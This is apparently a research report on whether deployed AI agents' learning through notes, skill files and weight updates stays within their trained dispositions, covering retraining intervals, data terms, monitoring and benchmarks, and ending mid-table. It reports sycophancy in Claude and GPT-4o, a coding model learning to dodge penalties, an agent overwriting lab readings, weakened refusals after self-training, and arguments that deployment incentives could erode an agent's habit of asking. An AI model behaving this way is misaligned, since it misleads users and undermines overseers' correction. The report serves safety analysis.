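Anthropic found sycophancy in Claude's conversations and then trained against it. Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) reports that an automatic grader found sycophancy in 9 per cent of conversations in which people asked for personal advice, and in 25 per cent of those about relationships. Claude was sycophantic in 18 per cent of conversations where people pushed back, compared with 9 per cent where they did not. The researchers turned the common forms of pushback into invented scenarios. Claude wrote two replies to each, and another copy of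 Claude graded them against the constitution.

Anthropic then tested the new models on real conversations that users had shared, in which older models had replied sycophantically. Claude Opus 4.7 was sycophantic about relationships half as often as Opus 4.6, and it also improved on other subjects. The two models also differed in many other ways, so Anthropic does not claim that the new training caused the improvement.

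It is unclear how much Cursor still relies on its customers' reactions. Cursor announced in August 2026 that SpaceX had bought it, and its product is now called Grok Build (Bonifacic 2026, *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified*). Cursor's *Introducing Grok 4.6* attributes the model's abilities to selected data, demonstrations generated by Grok 4.5, and reinforcement learning on a range of agent tasks. It does not mention live feedback.

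A separate judge does not remove the difficulty, because training then moves the model towards whatever the judge rewards. Anthropic wrote the standard its grader applies, so the grader's scores should match the company's intentions more closely than a thumbs-up does. The changes in Composer and GPT-4o support the claim that training on deployment data shapes what models do in deployment. But Composer learned to dodge penalties and GPT-4o learned to flatter, which weakens the claim that this training shapes models as their developers intend.

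## Deployments that developers cannot learn from

OpenAI could withdraw the flattering version of GPT-4o because its users' reactions reached the company within two days. But much of the work AI systems do leaves no record that a developer may train on. If the laboratory runs its agent under an ordinary business contract and the agent overwrites a batch of readings, the developer may keep a copy of the session for a month but may not train on it. If the laboratory runs a downloaded model on its own computers, the developer will not know the session happened.

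### What the terms allow

Until 2025, Anthropic did not train on consumers' chats. In *Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy* (2025), it asked people on its Free, Pro and Max plans to decide by 8 October whether it could train on their chats and Claude Code sessions. Anthropic keeps new and resumed sessions for five years if the user agrees and for 30 days otherwise. According to heise online's *Opt-out required* (2025), the company justified the longer period by saying that the models it was then releasing had begun development 18 to 24 months earlier.

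The change left out Claude for Work, the government and education versions, and the API, the interface through which other companies' software calls the model. Under the commercial terms quoted by ConductAtlas, a site that tracks such documents, Anthropic is not allowed to train on customers' content. A business can waive this restriction by turning on Development Partner Mode, a setting described in Anthropic's *Service Specific Terms*. So if two programmers give Claude Code the same job, one on a personal Max plan with training allowed and the other through an employer's API account, Anthropic can learn from the first session for five years but normally can't train on the second.

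OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance* similarly explains that the company may train on individuals' use of ChatGPT and Codex unless they opt out, but does not train on business or API use by default. Codex has a separate setting for training on full environments, which matters for agents because a transcript alone may omit files the agent worked with.

Under Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* (2026), the company can train on consumer chats while a setting called Keep Activity is on. When the setting is off, Google keeps new chats for 72 hours and doesn't train on them. Under its *Gemini API Additional Terms of Service* (2024), Google may use prompts and responses from unpaid use of the API to improve its products, but not those from paid use. A later version kept the rule for paid use. If a firm tested an agent on the free quota and then paid to run it, Google could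 therefore use data from the tests to improve its products, but not data from the paid work. In the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the United Kingdom, the 2024 terms apply the paid-use rule to free use as well.

Developers can still train on some conversations from users who have opted out. If someone who has opted out clicks a thumbs-down button in ChatGPT, OpenAI may train on the entire conversation. Feedback to Google can include the last 24 hours of the user's chats. According to ConductAtlas, Anthropic's January 2026 privacy policy also lets the company train on consumer conversations that its safety systems flag, even if the user has opted out. These exceptions tend to cover conversations in which a person or an automated system has already noticed a problem.

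### How much use is out of reach

No developer's terms give the share of its sessions it may train on, so the available figures are indirect. Anthropic published a prospectus for its public share offering in October 2026. A Chinese analysis of it, 华尔街见闻's *看了招股书，我终于知道为什么Anthropic不在乎用户了* (2026), reports revenue of $16.3 billion for the first half of the year. About 80 per cent came from customers who pay by usage and 20 per cent from subscriptions, some of which were Team and Enterprise plans, so individuals' share was lower still. Customers who bought through cloud companies' marketplaces accounted for 48 per cent, up from 11 per cent in 2023, a rise that EconoTimes' *Anthropic S-1 Shows Google’s $10 Billion Option* (2026) also reports.

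Revenue doesn't measure use directly, because free users bring in no money and a long agent run costs far more than a question about a recipe. But carry-over is most in doubt for long runs, and businesses buy a lot of them. The top 5 per cent of Claude Enterprise users who work with Claude Code spend about 20 times as much as Enterprise users without it.

Models with published weights account for another large share of these deployments. Tunguz, an investor, reports that such models produced 69.1 per cent of the tokens in a recent comparison of open and closed models on OpenRouter, a service that passes developers' requests to many companies' models. Their share was about a third in late 2025, according to NeuronFeed, which cites a report by Mozilla. OpenRouter attracts developers who like to switch between models, while many large firms buy directly from a laboratory or a cloud company,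 so the figure is a poor guide to AI use in general. It also excludes copies that people run on private machines. The Open Source Initiative's *The AI Era Arcs Toward Openness* lists privacy and control among the reasons for adopting open models, and both lead users to keep their transcripts to themselves.

| Where the model runs | Who can see a session | Whether the model's developer may train on it |
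|---|---|---|
| Consumer account, training allowed | The user and the developer | Yes |
| Consumer account, training refused | The user, and the developer while it stores the session | Only in exceptions such as feedback |
| Business account or API | The customer and, usually for 30 days, the developer's safety systems | Only if the customer opts in |
| Zero data retention | The customer, while the developer's software checks requests as they pass | No |
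| Downloaded model on a private machine | Whoever runs the machine | No session reaches the developer |
| OpenClaw using a model through an API | The user sees everything, and the model's provider sees what the harness sends | Only on the API's terms |

OpenClaw is hard for model providers to learn from because its memory stays on the user's computer, while the model may run elsewhere. The harness sends the notes it has loaded with each request, so the provider can see today's notes but not the hundreds of older ones in the files. If a note from March causes a mistake in June, a provider that keeps logs for 30 days has already deleted the session in which the agent wrote it. If the user runs a downloaded model on the same machine, no model provider receives any data.

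### Monitoring without training

Storing a session to look for abuse doesn't give a company the right to train on it. By default, OpenAI keeps API logs for up to 30 days to detect violations of its rules. These logs may contain prompts and responses, but OpenAI doesn't train on them. Approved customers can have zero data retention, which keeps their content out of these logs.

In June 2026 Anthropic restricted that option for its strongest models, starting with Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, and required 30 days of storage. Some attacks show up only across many requests. For example, *Data retention practices for Covered Models* (2026) describes attackers who send hundreds of slight variations of a forbidden prompt, hoping one works. By default, no employee can read the stored text, but a small group of approved reviewers can see it in particular cases, such as when software flags it.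 A tamper-proof log records each time they do.

Many customers, especially in regulated industries, would not accept Anthropic's data retention requirement. Microsoft restricted its own staff's use of the models, according to Willing's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* (2026). Less than three months after imposing the rule, Anthropic announced a replacement in *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*. Under the new system, activity records can stay in the customer's own cloud account, Anthropic's software searches them for patterns, and the alerts go to the customer's staff. Until the system is ready, eligible customers can use the newest generally available models, including Claude Fable 5.2, with zero retention (Anthropic, *Covered Models*, 2026). In OpenAI's version, described in *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models*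 (2026), OpenAI sees the category and severity of an alert but none of the text.

Such alerts can support some corrections. Suppose a new model keeps acting after a user has told it to stop, and alerts in that category rise from 2 to 20 per million sessions in the week after release. The count alone would justify going back to the previous model. But to retrain the new model, the developer has to build similar tasks, which requires knowing which tools the agent had, what the user said and what the agent did next. Under OpenAI's system, the customer may choose to share those details, but the company can't look them up.

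Monitors also look for predefined categories of activity. Anthropic's system looks for serious misuse, including attempts to develop cyber or biological weapons and signs of stolen credentials. The command that overwrote the laboratory's readings was a normal feature of licensed software, so it would not stand out.

The scientist could still report the failure. One precise complaint that includes the manual page and the command might let a developer recreate it and train against it as well as a thousand transcripts would. But developers won't get a report if nobody notices the damage or if the customer has reasons to keep it quiet. A laboratory that loses a client's data, for example, may prefer to tell its lawyers before the developer.

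### The arithmetic of rare behaviour

Even with good access to transcripts, rare behaviour takes a lot of sessions to find. If a model does something harmful in a fraction p of sessions, and the sessions are independent, then

chance of seeing no case in n sessions = (1 − p)^n ≈ e^(−pn)

If one session in 100,000 contains a case, a random sample of 100,000 sessions has a 37 per cent chance of containing none. A developer who wants a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one case needs about 300,000 sessions, or 600,000 if the judge that reads them misses half of the real cases. False alarms are a bigger problem. If the judge wrongly flags 1 per cent of harmless sessions, 300,000 sessions would produce about 3,000 false alarms but contain an average of only three real cases.

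The sessions a developer can see are not a random sample, because customers don't opt out at random. If they did, a large developer would lose some data but little knowledge. With only a tenth of its sessions visible, it would need ten times as much total use to collect a sample of the same size.

Suppose a service handles 10 million sessions a day, and the developer can see 2 million of them. Another million, none of which it can see, come from agents connected to hospital record systems. One in 10,000 of these hospital sessions sends a patient's file to the wrong person, which makes 100 cases a day. After a month, the developer has seen 60 million sessions without a single case. By the usual statistical rule, it could be 95 per cent confident that the rate is below 3 in 60 million, or one in 20 million. That limit is correct for sessions like those it sees, but the rate in the hospital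 sessions is 2,000 times higher. Seeing more sessions of the same kind would make the developer more confident without correcting the error.

If one visible session in 10,000 did involve a similar record system, the developer would see 200 such sessions a day. At the same failure rate, it would need about 30,000 of them for a 95 per cent chance of catching at least one failure, which would take about 150 days. Software that picked out the relevant sessions would spare the developer from reading the others, but it wouldn't shorten the wait. A simulated record system could produce 30,000 runs much sooner, but only if the developer thought to build one and made it realistic enough for the fault to appear.

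### The same weights everywhere

One could reply that a developer doesn't need to see every session, because the same weights run in all of them. If a Max subscriber's transcript shows Claude Code deleting a folder without asking, and Anthropic trains that habit away, a bank that uses the next version gets the correction too. The bank's programmers use the same harness and much the same programming languages, so the situations are similar. There is also evidence that training transfers between less similar situations. Kutasov and colleagues improved how Claude behaved with tools by training it on conversations in which it only gave advice.

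But Claude 4 and the search-trained models that Yang and colleagues studied behaved better in conversation than with tools, so a developer who saw only the chats would have been wrongly reassured. Lessons from the use developers can see therefore plausibly carry over to similar use they can't see. Whether they carry over to work with tools that consumers don't have, such as a hospital's record system or a bank's payment controls, is an open question.

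Memory can also make a familiar task different in kind. In the experiment by Shao and colleagues, notes on ordinary programming may have weakened a coding agent's refusals. If such a fault depends on a year of one company's notes, it won't appear in a consumer's fresh session with the same weights, so a developer who corrects behaviour only in fresh sessions won't find it.

Safeguards can also hide a model's behaviour. Claude Fable 5.1's safeguards block some requests in biology and computer security, so consumers' transcripts can't show how the model would handle them if they weren't blocked. Only the approved partners who use Claude Mythos 5.1 can see that behaviour.

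Some deployments run different weights from the developer's current model. When the 30-day rule arrived, Anthropic's customers with zero retention could stay on older Claude models, and customers who stay miss whatever the newer models corrected. People who download a model can alter its weights or never update it. In these deployments, a developer may know exactly what is wrong and have a corrected version ready but still depend on someone else to install it.

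## Retraining intervals and the speed of learning in deployment

Even a developer that can see everything its agents do can correct their habits only when it releases new weights. Cursor released new weights every five hours, but most developers take weeks or months. Between releases, agents keep adding notes, skill files and tools. Correction therefore depends on how often the weights change and how much agents learn between changes.

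### How often the weights change

The dates below come from Anthropic's *Release notes* (2026) and, for OpenAI, from endoflife.date (2026), a site that tracks software versions.

| Model line | Releases | Days between releases |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus | 4.5 (24 Nov 2025), 4.6 (5 Feb 2026), 4.7 (16 Apr), 4.8 (28 May), 5 (24 Jul), 5.5 (22 Sep) | 73, 70, 42, 57, 60 |
| Claude Sonnet | 4.5 (29 Sep 2025), 4.6 (17 Feb 2026), 5 (30 Jun), 5.5 (28 Sep) | 141, 133, 90 |
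| Claude Haiku | 4.5 (15 Oct 2025), 5.5 (7 Oct 2026) | 357 |
| GPT Sol | 6.1 (29 Sep 2026), 6.2 (17 Nov) | 49 |

A new Opus model came out every 60 days on average, compared with the 111 days between Opus 4.1 and Opus 4.5. Users of Haiku, the cheapest line, waited almost a year for a new model. Some updates come between named releases. In February 2026, for example, OpenAI changed the style and quality of GPT-5.2 Instant's responses without changing the model's name (OpenAI, 2026).

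A new model's knowledge ends some time before its release. Opus 5 came out on 24 July 2026, but its knowledge stopped in May, according to *Claude Debuts Another Opus*, so its newest training text was 54 to 84 days old at release. This is only a rough guide to how long a correction takes to reach a new model, because developers may use more recent transcripts in post-training.

Customers can also put off switching to a newer model. Anthropic removed Opus 4.1 from its own apps in January 2026 but kept it on the API until 5 August, a year after its release, so a company could run the same weights for that whole year.

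Memory changes much more often than models are retrained. Until July 2026, Claude's apps summarised what they had stored about a user once a day. Now Claude updates individual entries during the conversation.

### Agents with and without their experience

An agent's score can rise without any learning if later tasks are easier. *Continual Learning Bench* (Asawa, Glaze and colleagues, 2026) accounts for this by comparing each agent with a copy that starts every problem from scratch.

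In one of their six tasks, an agent answers 40 questions about an unfamiliar database of product reviews. The tables have cryptic names, and prices are in cents for electronics but in dollars for everything else. The agent can run up to 15 exploratory queries per question and scores higher if it uses fewer, so it helps to remember the price rule. Halfway through, the researchers rename tables and reformat columns, so some of what the agent has learned is no longer true.

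They calculated how much of the possible improvement each agent achieved:

normalised gain = (score with experience − score without) ÷ (maximum score − score without)

An agent that scores 0.40 out of 1 without experience and 0.55 with it has a gain of 25 per cent, because it made a quarter of the possible improvement. The best of the 12 systems, Claude Sonnet 4.6 with its full history in the context, gained 25.4 per cent, and the worst gained 6.2 per cent. GPT-5.4 gained about 20 per cent with either its full history or a memory system that retrieved relevant notes. It gained only 8.6 per cent with a system that maintained a playbook of lessons, which cost more than three times as much as the full history. The benchmark's public leaderboard, Snorkel AI's *Continual Learning Bench*, shows a similar range.

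Learning varied widely between tasks, which the average does not show. Claude Sonnet 4.6 quickly learned to forecast furniture sales, but experience barely helped it fix problems in a shared codebase or beat a poker opponent with exploitable habits.

Asawa and colleagues measured the gain on the first problem after each change in conditions separately from later gains, to see what carried over. GPT-5.4 with its full history gained almost nothing on those first problems. Most of its improvement came from repeated exposure to the same conditions, and it did worse when they changed. Claude Sonnet 4.6 with a notepad carried over the most but adapted less well to new information.

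*ContinualSkillBench* (Guan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gave agents 100 tasks in a row in each of five fields, including law and healthcare. After every task, the agents saw the grader's feedback and could write or revise skill files. They scored 0.51 on average, about 16 per cent higher than the 0.44 they scored when doing each task from scratch. Because the researchers chose and ordered the tasks so that later ones reused earlier skills, a more varied workload would probably produce a smaller gain.

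The skill files contributed little. In a further comparison across two models and three fields, agents scored 0.469 from scratch, 0.585 with their history and feedback, and 0.582 when they could also maintain skill files. The files helped when a task required an exact answer or a fixed procedure, but agents without them usually did better on open-ended work. *SkillLearnBench* (2026) reports the same pattern. It also reports that skill files improved over several rounds when a teacher gave feedback, but agents revising their files without outside information drifted from correct methods.

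### Good files and bad files

Well-written files can help a great deal. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SkillsBench*, tested 18 combinations of model and harness on 87 tasks, with and without skill files prepared by people. The files raised the average pass rate from 33.9 to 50.5 per cent. When three of the agents had to write their own files before attempting a task, they did 8.1 to 11.5 percentage points worse than with no files. Sometimes they never found the files they had written, and sometimes the files contained confidently stated errors. Writing them also took effort away from the task.

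These agents were writing from general knowledge, not from experience. *FinSkillBench* (2026) describes a similar failure on investment tasks, and leaves open whether such files would help if agents kept, tested and corrected them over many attempts. There is some evidence that they might from *SkillsBench* tasks, where an automatic method described in *Skill∞* (2026) reached a pass rate of 60.7 per cent, compared with 56.4 per cent for files written by people and 45.5 per cent with none. But its files are specific to each task, so the result is little evidence of how much an agent would carry over to a different one.

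Files can also change how an agent works without improving its results. In *Evaluating AGENTS.md* (2026), programming agents followed a project's instruction files and tested and explored more thoroughly, but did not perform significantly better. Measuring only performance would miss this change in behavior.

An agent can also be given a lesson that doesn't apply to its current task. In an example from *Task-Specific Agent Memory For Continual Learning* (2026), an agent learns a repair rule from errors at the limits of a range, and a shared memory may later supply that rule when the agent is fixing a sorting problem.

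AI agents still struggle with longer professional work. *Continual Learning Exam* has 120 tasks, each a series of five linked assignments that an agent must pass in order. The best system, Claude Code with Opus 5, passed 47.7 per cent of the assignments and finished 23.3 per cent of the tasks. Feedback and a second try added a median of 5.3 percentage points across 17 systems. These figures don't show how much retained knowledge helped, because the researchers did not run the same agents with their memory reset before each series.

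Agents may learn faster as models improve. Anthropic reports that notes improved Claude Fable 5's play in the card game Slay the Spire three times as much as Opus 4.8's. Developers can also train the skill of keeping notes. *SkillOS* (2026) describes a small model trained by reinforcement learning to manage skill files for agents whose weights stay fixed. On one set of tasks, this training improved results by 7.9 points for a small agent and 9.5 for a stronger one. This supports the skill step, because how fast these agents learned depended on training.

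Agents cannot yet improve as people do over years of practice. Collectively, they do far more research work than any one scientist, but they can't use that experience to learn to handle a whole project as well as a capable researcher. *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* (2026), a review of the field, concludes that current agents cannot reliably improve from experience over long deployments and keep repeating the same errors.

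### How much learning is ahead of training

A simple model combines the two speeds:

uncovered learning = learning rate × (retraining interval + feedback delay)

Uncovered learning is whatever an agent has learned that its developer has not yet trained on. The feedback delay is the time it takes for evidence about a piece of learning to reach the training data and for the resulting model to be released. The formula gives the amount of uncovered learning just before a new release, when it is largest.

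Suppose an agent writes 10 useful notes a day. If the developer retrains every 5 hours with a delay of 1 hour, the two add up to a quarter of a day, so at most 2.5 notes are not yet covered by training. With an interval of 180 days and a delay of 30, the maximum is 2,100. With the 60 days between Opus releases and a delay of 70 days, about the middle of the range for Opus 5, it is 1,300. More than half of those come from the delay, so more frequent releases would not help much unless the training data were also more recent.

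The model's most important assumption is that retraining covers the notes at all. Many notes sit on customers' machines or under contracts that forbid training on them. If the developer can learn from only a share c of them, then after t days

uncovered learning = learning rate × [(1 − c) × t + c × (interval + delay)]

When the developer can't see half the notes, the five-hour cycle leaves about 1,826 notes uncovered after a year, and the 180-day cycle leaves up to 2,875. The faster cycle therefore leaves only about a third fewer notes uncovered, whereas its advantage was more than 800 to 1 when the developer could see every note.

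The model also gives every note equal weight, though in practice a thousand notes about folder names may matter less than one stating that a destructive command is allowed. A note is counted as safe once the developer has trained on it, although that training can teach the wrong habit, as Composer's needless questions showed. But a note that training hasn't covered isn't necessarily dangerous, because the agent may use it exactly as its developers would want.

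The learning rate may not be constant either. If bad habits multiply and each round of retraining removes 80 per cent of them, they still become more common over time when they grow by more than about 21 per cent a week with rounds 60 days apart, or about 6.5 per cent a week with rounds 180 days apart.

### Results that arrive late

Cursor could retrain every few hours partly because programmers react to an edit within minutes. Other work takes much longer to judge. If an agent forecasts a shop's sales for the next quarter, nobody can tell how good the forecast was for about 90 days. At 10 notes a day, the agent can write 900 notes before the first result arrives, however often it is retrained. Waiting for the next retraining run then adds up to about 2 notes if runs are five hours apart, and up to 600 if they are 60 days apart.

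Late results slow the agent's learning too, since it can't learn from an outcome it hasn't seen, but it can still write notes while it waits. The drift in *SkillLearnBench* came from agents that kept revising their files without new information. On long tasks, an agent may therefore accumulate untested beliefs faster than useful skills, while its developer has no results to grade them against.

A developer can shorten the wait by grading the steps, for example by checking whether the forecasting agent used the right data on the first day, but this catches only mistakes that are visible in the steps.

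### Notes written by an earlier model

Retraining replaces the weights but leaves the notes unchanged. A skill file written for Opus 4.5 in November 2025 could have served six successive Opus models by the following September. Li and colleagues note that such files work across models because they are ordinary files. They also work across companies, since Anthropic published the format as an open standard in December 2025.

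Some models can also use their predecessors' reasoning, which an application can send back on later turns. According to Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes* (2026), Claude Fable 5.1 can use reasoning preserved from earlier Claude models, but earlier models can't use reasoning from Fable 5.1.

In the laboratory, a new model with a stronger habit of asking would still inherit the old note that "reconcile" was allowed. If it is also better at using notes, as Fable 5 was in the card game, it may follow that note more faithfully than its predecessor did. Menon and colleagues saw a related problem within single runs, when some newer models took over an older model's work and continued its drift.

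A better model may instead recognise that the note is out of date. Anthropic lets Opus 5 run the "dreaming" process that reorganises its hosted agents' memories, so a customer can have a newer model review an older one's notes. This review can catch a contradiction or a missing expiry date, but it can't establish whether a scientist gave permission in March unless somebody kept a record.

Developers can test for these problems by running a new model with old memories before release. Pacchiardi and colleagues propose testing learning systems on long simulated histories, pausing the learning at intervals to measure behaviour. They warn that small differences in early experience may lead to very different behaviour later, so a developer who tests 100 histories may miss the kind that one customer has. They also suggest mechanisms that pause or reverse a system's learning when it goes wrong, which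 would help customers before new weights are available.

### Comparison with the human case

Pope estimated that culture builds up information about 100,000 times as fast as genes do. If deployed agents learned that much faster than retraining allows, they would gain as much in 52 seconds as a new model adds in 60 days. No published measurement shows agents learning at close to that speed.

The *SkillsBench* results allow a rough comparison between the gain from a new model release and the gain from skill files. In the same harness and without skill files, Opus 4.7 passed 42.1 per cent of the tasks and Opus 4.8, released 42 days later, passed 45.7 per cent. Skill files written by people raised Opus 4.7's rate by 11.1 points, about three times as much as the new release did. But the files Opus 4.7 wrote for itself, in a different harness, lowered its rate by 8.1 points. Test scores are not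 Pope's units of learning, and a difference of 3.6 points between two models may be partly chance. The benchmarks also run for only tens or hundreds of tasks, so they would miss gains that build up over years. Even so, they give no sign of a system learning fast enough in deployment to get far beyond its training.

Retraining alone can't support the strong conclusion that AI systems always use what they learn in deployment in ways that fit their trained dispositions. Whenever the retraining interval and the delay are longer than zero, systems learn some things before training can address them, and only carry-over from earlier training can keep the use of that learning within trained dispositions.

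The weak conclusion, that failures stay small and correctable, has better support, because agents' gains between releases have been modest so far and the intervals between Opus and Sonnet releases have shortened. The conclusion holds best for an agent whose sessions the developer can train on and whose mistakes show up within days. If an agent keeps private notes and its results take months to arrive, faster retraining would change little, and its owner's checks on the notes matter more.

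## Weight updates after release

Most AI systems learn between releases only through new text or new software, while their weights stay fixed, but researchers have built some that adjust their own weights while they work. This matters for the argument from training feedback because a gradient step changes the weights that encode a system's trained dispositions, whereas a note leaves those dispositions in place and gives the system new information to act on.

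### Training on the text at hand

Test-time training is training that a system does on the particular case in front of it. Tandon, Dalal and colleagues (2025), in *End-to-End Test-Time Training for Long Context*, used it to give a model a cheaper memory for long texts. An ordinary transformer consults every earlier token each time it produces a new one, so each token costs more as the text grows. Their model consults only the last 8,000 tokens or so and stores what came before in its weights. It works through a text in blocks of about 1,000 tokens:

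1. The model predicts each token in the block from the tokens before it, as in pretraining.
2. The software measures the loss and takes one gradient step.
3. The model reads the next block with the new weights.

The inner loop takes about 128 steps on a text of 128,000 tokens, and the model returns to its original weights before the next text.

Earlier researchers had taken such steps with models from standard pretraining, which does not prepare a model for them. Standard pretraining looks for weights that predict well as they stand, but test-time training needs weights that predict well after some further steps. Tandon and colleagues therefore added an outer loop, which runs during training, before any user sees the model. It treats each training text as if a user had supplied it, runs the whole inner loop on it, and then adjusts the starting weights to lower the average loss along the way:

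inner loop: wᵢ = wᵢ₋₁ − learning rate × slope of the loss on block i

outer loop: choose w₀ so that the loss on block i, predicted with wᵢ₋₁, is as low as possible on average

A model with a single weight, w, shows why the two kinds of training can produce different weights. Suppose it reads manuals and letters equally often, and its loss is 4w² on a manual and (w − 10)² on a letter. Standard pretraining minimises the average loss and settles at w = 2. If the model then takes one gradient step on the text it is reading, with a learning rate of 0.1, its average loss falls from 40 to 20.8. If it starts at w = 8 instead, its average loss is 130 before the step but 6.4 after it. One step removes most of the error on manuals but little of the error on letters, so starting close to the best weight for letters gives a lower average loss after the step.

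In a simplified network with no other memory, the inner loop helped only slightly when the starting weights were ordinary ones. When the outer loop chose the starting weights, the network did almost as well as one that could consult the whole text. The largest models had 3 billion weights. On texts of 128,000 tokens, the model with test-time training had a lower loss than a standard transformer and processed them 2.7 times as fast.

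The method compresses its input and loses details. When Tandon and colleagues hid a pass-key in 128,000 tokens of unrelated text, the standard transformer retrieved it 99 per cent of the time and theirs 6 per cent. A single early instruction to stay out of the payments folder could be lost in the same way. Training was 3.4 times slower than usual on short texts, which is where developers spend most of their computation.

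### Training on a single problem

A second line of work has no outer loop. In *Learning to Discover at Test Time*, Yuksekgonul, Koceja and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to train gpt-oss-120b, an open OpenAI model, on one hard problem at a time. In each of 50 steps, the model wrote 512 candidate solutions, often starting from its better earlier ones. A program scored them, and the software then adjusted a small set of added weights. A run cost about $500.

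The method set a new record on nearly every problem attempted. It improved a bound in a problem posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős from 0.380924 to 0.380876. It also produced a program for a graphics chip that ran in 2,198 microseconds, compared with 4,531 for the best human entry in a competition.

These runs need one excellent solution and have no use for a reliable model, so the objective rewards rare successes:

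objective = log of the average of e^(β × reward)

Suppose one version of the model scores 0.5 on every attempt, while another scores 0 nine times out of ten and 1 the tenth time. The steady version has the higher average reward, 0.5 to 0.1, but with β at 10 the erratic version scores higher, 7.7 to 5.0. Yuksekgonul and colleagues point out that a very low average reward is acceptable if the model sets a record once. They penalise the model for moving away from its original probabilities, but they score only the solution.

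Later work varies which part of the system learns. In *Evolving in Thought Space* (2026), a small model trains during the search and supplies the strategy, while a much larger model stays fixed and writes the solutions. *SIA* (2026) reuses the objective of Yuksekgonul and colleagues in an agent that changes both its harness and its weights. *Consolidating Reasoning with Test-Time Training* (2026) brings back the outer loop. Its inner loop trains the model on a set of reasoning attempts, and its outer loop trains the model to write a final solution based on what it learned in the inner loop.

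### What the outer loop rewards

The skill step of the argument holds in a strong form where there is an outer loop, because the developers trained directly for the ability to improve from a few gradient steps, whereas in-context learning emerged as a by-product of pretraining. A contribution to *Are we in a continual learning overhang?* calls the design of Tandon and colleagues "essentially meta-learned fine-tuning". The runs on single problems fit the skill step less well. The model uses its trained ability to write code, but people wrote the learning rule, and no earlier training prepared the weights for it.

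None of this supports the disposition step. The outer loop in *End-to-End Test-Time Training* rewards only predicting the next token after adaptation. Tandon and colleagues used pretrained models without instruction training or reinforcement learning, so the models had no refusals or habits of asking to preserve or lose.

A developer could train for those too. An outer loop can score the adapted model on any task, so it could have a model read a hundred blocks of text and take the hundred steps, then test it with a request it should refuse. Training would then favour starting weights whose good behaviour survives adaptation. This would be the most direct way to make the carry-over step hold for weight updates.

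Inner-loop updates would work best for the amount of adaptation the outer loop had trained for. A model that read a million tokens a day and never reset would take about 1,000 inner steps a day, or 365,000 in a year. Tandon and colleagues' outer loop covered 128. To keep learning stable and limit computation, they let the inner loop adjust only about 88 million of one model's 760 million weights. They also placed a fixed layer beside each adjustable one to protect knowledge from pretraining. The fixed layers might also protect dispositions, but that would need a separate test.

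### Updates that last

Resetting the weights after each text or problem keeps any damage short-lived, but an agent that learned in deployment would keep its updates. The third essay in Rohan Subramani and colleagues' six-essay sequence *Implications of Continual Learning for LLM Agents* (2026), *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?*, distinguishes such agents by three properties of their updates. Updates are bounded if they can move the agent only a limited distance from the version its developer tested. They are legible if a person can read what the agent has learned. They may also belong to one copy of the agent or be shared among many. All three properties are matters of degree, and the risks are greatest when updates are unbounded, opaque and shared.

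Applied to systems in this report, the distinctions come out roughly as follows:

| System | How far it can move from the tested version | Can a person read the update? | Who shares it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code's notes | Limited, since the weights stay fixed and the user can delete the notes | Yes | One user or project |
| Test-time training on a text | About 128 steps, then a reset | No | One session |
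| Reinforcement learning on one problem | 50 steps on a small set of added weights | No, though the solution is readable | One run |
| Cursor's live training of Composer | Changes add up over many cycles, with tests before each release | No | Every user |

Weight updates are opaque now, but interpretability research may find ways to read them. Storing lessons as text doesn't guarantee a limit on what a system learns, either. The notes in Shao and colleagues' experiment were readable, yet they were accompanied by a large drop in refusals.

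### Work that nobody chose for its lessons

Subramani and colleagues describe several ways lasting updates could change an agent's values, including the spread of values between copies and the choice of training tasks. Before release, a developer can remove tasks that reward bad habits and add others that teach good ones, but an agent that learns on the job trains on whatever tasks its employer gives it. Deployment becomes another stage of post-training that optimizes for success at the job.

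Some jobs reward the wrong things. Staff who bill by the hour can become less honest about their time, and salespeople can become more manipulative. Suppose the laboratory's agent updated its weights each night according to how much of the backlog it had cleared. Stopping to ask would again reduce its reward, so each night's training would slightly weaken its habit of asking, though nobody at the laboratory wanted that. The essay's nearest existing example is an experiment in which researchers trained an agent to help a simulated student with homework while avoiding signs that an AI had written it.

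The other route is reflection. The essay borrows Richard Ngo's term value systematisation for the process by which an agent comes to treat its old values as special cases of simpler, broader ones. People do this when they start with ordinary moral intuitions and become utilitarians, who care mainly about total welfare. An agent trained to be helpful, harmless and honest will meet cases where these values conflict, and may resolve the conflict by ranking one above the others. It may also meet situations where nobody has said what people would want. Developers sometimes invite reflection too. In Claude's constitution, Anthropic hopes that Claude will examine its values and come to endorse them.

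Reasoning about values can have good effects, as when someone extends moral concern to animals, or terrible ones, as when someone concludes that ending all suffering justifies killing everyone. Until recently, a model's conclusions hardly mattered because they were lost when the session ended. A reviewer could find and delete a line in a text memory that ranks helpfulness above honesty, but a weight update doesn't store that ranking as a line of text that can be deleted.

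Subramani and colleagues acknowledge that several other researchers doubt agents will reflect in this way, since an agent can think hard about how to reach a goal without asking whether the goal is worth reaching. They reply that planning often involves asking whether a subgoal is worth pursuing, so a capable agent will have the habit of questioning goals. They concede that it is less obvious whether the agent would question its most basic goals. The case for this route rests on argument and human examples, which makes it weaker than the case about job incentives.

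### Safety training that no longer comes last

Developers currently do their safety work near the end of training, and then the weights stop changing. Subramani and colleagues call this the last-mover advantage. They credit Samuel Knoche's *Are we in a continual learning overhang?* with a similar point about frozen weights. If a model keeps learning after release, the last changes to its weights come from the work it does in deployment.

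If an agent's weights are updated after release, tests done before release are less informative about the agent people use. A developer can run thousands of test scenarios on a fixed model, but can't easily simulate several months of experience in which one event leads to another. The developer can test the agent repeatedly after release, but this takes additional resources.

Developers also leave some dangerous material out of pretraining to keep models from learning it. A model with fixed weights can use only as much of that material as it can take in from its context. An agent that learns continually could retain it permanently, and a malicious user could supply it one harmless-looking piece at a time, which is harder to catch than a whole data set submitted for fine-tuning.

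### Self-training on harmless tasks

The best evidence on the effects of continuing ability training after safety training comes from Shao and colleagues, who studied weight updates as well as memory. They used Absolute Zero, a method in which one model invents programming puzzles, solves them, and learns from whether its answers are correct when a computer runs the code. People supply no training data. The researchers compared four Qwen2.5 models before and after this self-training, measuring the percentage of safe replies on HarmBench, which has 400 harmful requests, and SALAD-Bench, which has about 21,000. They also gave the coding models 160 requests for malicious software.

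| Model | HarmBench | SALAD-Bench | Malicious code refused | Mathematics score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
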